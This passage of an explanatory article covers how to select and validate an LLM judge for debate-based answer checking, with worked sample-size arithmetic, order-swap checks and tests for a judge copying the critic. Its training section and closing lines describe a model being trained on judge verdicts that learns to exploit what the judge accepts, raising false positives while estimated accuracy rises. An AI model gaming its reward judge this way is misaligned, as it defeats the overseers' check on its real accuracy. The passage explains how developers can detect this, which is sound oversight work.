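Even the 400-answer pilot would miss a true ten-point difference about a third of the time. Card and colleagues warn that small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. With only 12 disagreements, a result is significant only if the split is ten to two or wider, which is a difference of at least 20 points. If the true difference is ten points, any significant result will therefore be at least twice as large.

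These problems get worse when the developer divides the results by subject. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models for unfair treatment, reports any category with fewer than 25 pairs as an insufficient sample. It calculates that reliably detecting a three-to-one split takes about 30 disagreements, while a two-to-one split, like the one between B and C, takes about 70.

Comparing two judges takes fewer labelled answers when they agree more often. If B and C disagreed on only 15% of wrong answers, the 400-answer pilot could reliably detect a difference of about nine points between them. Judges from the same family tend to make the same mistakes, so they may be easier to rank than judges from different families.

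A developer usually doesn't know beforehand how often the candidate judges will disagree. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* (McCray, Titman and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in a trial of an extra scan for pancreatic cancer. The trial needed between 186 and 598 patients to detect the hoped-for rise in sensitivity, depending on how closely the two diagnostic methods agreed, so the researchers planned to recalculate the sample size partway through.

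A developer could label 200 answers, count the disagreements and then decide how many more to label. Stopping as soon as the *p*-value falls below 0.05 would be a mistake, because testing repeatedly as labels come in makes a false positive more likely.

The 400 answers also need to come from different problems. Four attempts at each of 100 problems would provide less information, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

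### Repeating the test with the debate

The next step is to show each judge the same 400 answers with the debate transcript attached. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Judge, with the debate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False positive rate | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 214 | 36 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 25.6 points |
| B | 210 | 28 | 85.5% | 17.5% | 28.2 points |
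| C | 230 | 40 | 87.5% | 25% | 25.2 points |

A improves the most, as expected, but B is still the best filter. The choice of judge depends on how well it performs after seeing the debate, and the size of its improvement helps a developer decide whether the debate is worth running. The gap between A and B is now only eight wrong answers. If they disagreed on 30 answers, the *p*-value would be 0.14, so a developer with other reasons to prefer A would need more labels before ruling it out.

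The prompt can change these results. The simpler prompt helped Elasky and colleagues' Qwen judge but lowered the macro-F1 of gpt-oss-20B in debate by 5.5 points. Formatting may explain part of that drop, since the share of verdicts the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%.

A developer should try more than one prompt with each candidate and choose between the prompts on a separate set of labelled answers. A comparison of two judges should include only the answers on which both gave a readable verdict, and should report how many were left out. Yang and colleagues also recommend keeping the raw output and every intermediate verdict, so that the developer can trace a change in the score to its cause.

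### Swapping the speakers and reading the verdicts

The developer then runs the debates again with the speakers in the opposite order. In a two-sided debate, the debaters swap positions and labels. In a proposer-critic debate where both write at the same time, the critic's speech can come first in each round.

Strong judges also need this check. MiniMax-M2.7, the most accurate judge on one of Yang and colleagues' datasets, changed 14.7% of its verdicts on another when the order of the two answers was reversed. Suppose B changes its verdict on 60 of the 400 answers. One of the two verdicts must be wrong each time, so these reversals alone add 7.5 points to B's error rate, averaged over the two orders. The developer could accept an answer only if B accepts it in both orders. This would let through fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones.

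The next check is whether the judge examines the critic's claims. After the debate, A accepted 214 right and 36 wrong answers, suspiciously close to the critic's own 216 and 32. The critic misjudged 56 answers, rejecting 24 right ones and endorsing 32 wrong ones. If A now agrees with the critic on nearly all of these, including many that A had judged correctly alone, it is probably copying the critic.

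The written verdicts also help in comparing the judges. Elasky and colleagues reviewed about 20 programming verdicts of each kind: right answers accepted, wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected and wrong answers rejected. It is a good sign if the judge devised its own test and worked through it. It is a bad sign if the judge repeated a debater's claim or tested only the inputs that the debaters supplied. Judges tested only those inputs in 35% to 70% of the cases where they accepted a wrong program.

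False objections deserve particular attention. In one of Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic traced a correct program but failed to update a counter, then repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the mistake. A judge that doesn't trace the program itself could easily accept the objection.

If B passes these checks, the developer can choose it as a filter. Its scores on these 400 answers are probably slightly too high, because the developer picked it for doing well on them. A new labelled sample will give a fairer estimate.

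### Watching the judge during training

If B's verdicts become training rewards, B's error rates can rise as the model learns what B accepts. The original 400 answers can't show this rise, because they came from the model before training. To measure it, the developer needs to set aside problems with known answers, never train on them, and have the current model attempt them at regular intervals.

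B's acceptance rate alone is not enough. If *t* is the share of right answers that a judge accepts and *f* is its false positive rate, the model's accuracy can be estimated from the acceptance rate:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{acceptance rate} - f}{t - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate both rates from labelled answers. With the debate, B accepted 87.5% of correct answers and 17.5% of incorrect ones. If B accepts 70% of answers after the model is trained, the formula gives an accuracy of 75%, up from the original 60%. But if B's false positive rate has meanwhile risen to 50%, the model's true accuracy is 53%, so training has made it worse despite the higher estimate.

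A judge's error rates can differ greatly depending on which model's answers it marks, even without such training. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark answers to biology questions. The difference between *t* and *f* was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's, which made its verdicts on Gemma's answers almost useless. Labels collected for one model's answers therefore can't establish how well a judge will mark another's.

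Each check needs enough wrong answers to estimate the judge's false positive rate. With 100 wrong answers, a rate of 17.5% has a margin of error of about seven points. If the model is right 80% of the time, getting 100 wrong answers takes about 500 attempts. The developer should also decide in advance what result would stop training, such as a false positive rate above 30%. They should track how many right answers the judge rejects as well.

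### When there are no labels

Without labels, a developer can still discard judges whose verdicts change when they judge the same answer again or when the speakers swap places. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) narrowed the choice of judges for a dental hygiene coach with checks that need no expert labels, before experts reviewed the results. Such checks don't show that the remaining judges are accurate, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

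The next step is to pay experts to label only the answers on which two judges disagree, which is enough to find out which judge is better. For B and C without the debate, that would be 74 to 90 answers instead of 400. To estimate either judge's error rates, the developer would also need labels for a random sample of the other answers, since both judges may have accepted the same wrong answers.

*Metric Match* (2026) uses model-generated labels to choose a representative sample for people to label. This reduced the error in estimates of a judge's reliability by an average of 18.7% compared with random selection. The method was designed for measures based on correlation, so it may help less with false positive rates.

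Another option is to plant errors in answers that experts have confirmed are correct, then count how many each judge catches. Planted errors may be easier to find than errors the model makes on its own, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

Model ratings can reduce the number of expert labels needed, but *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that expert ratings remain the standard for safety assessment. A developer who can't get any expert labels may still find the judge useful for sorting answers in low-stakes work. Training a model on the judge's verdicts would be reckless, because the developer couldn't tell when the model had begun to exploit them.
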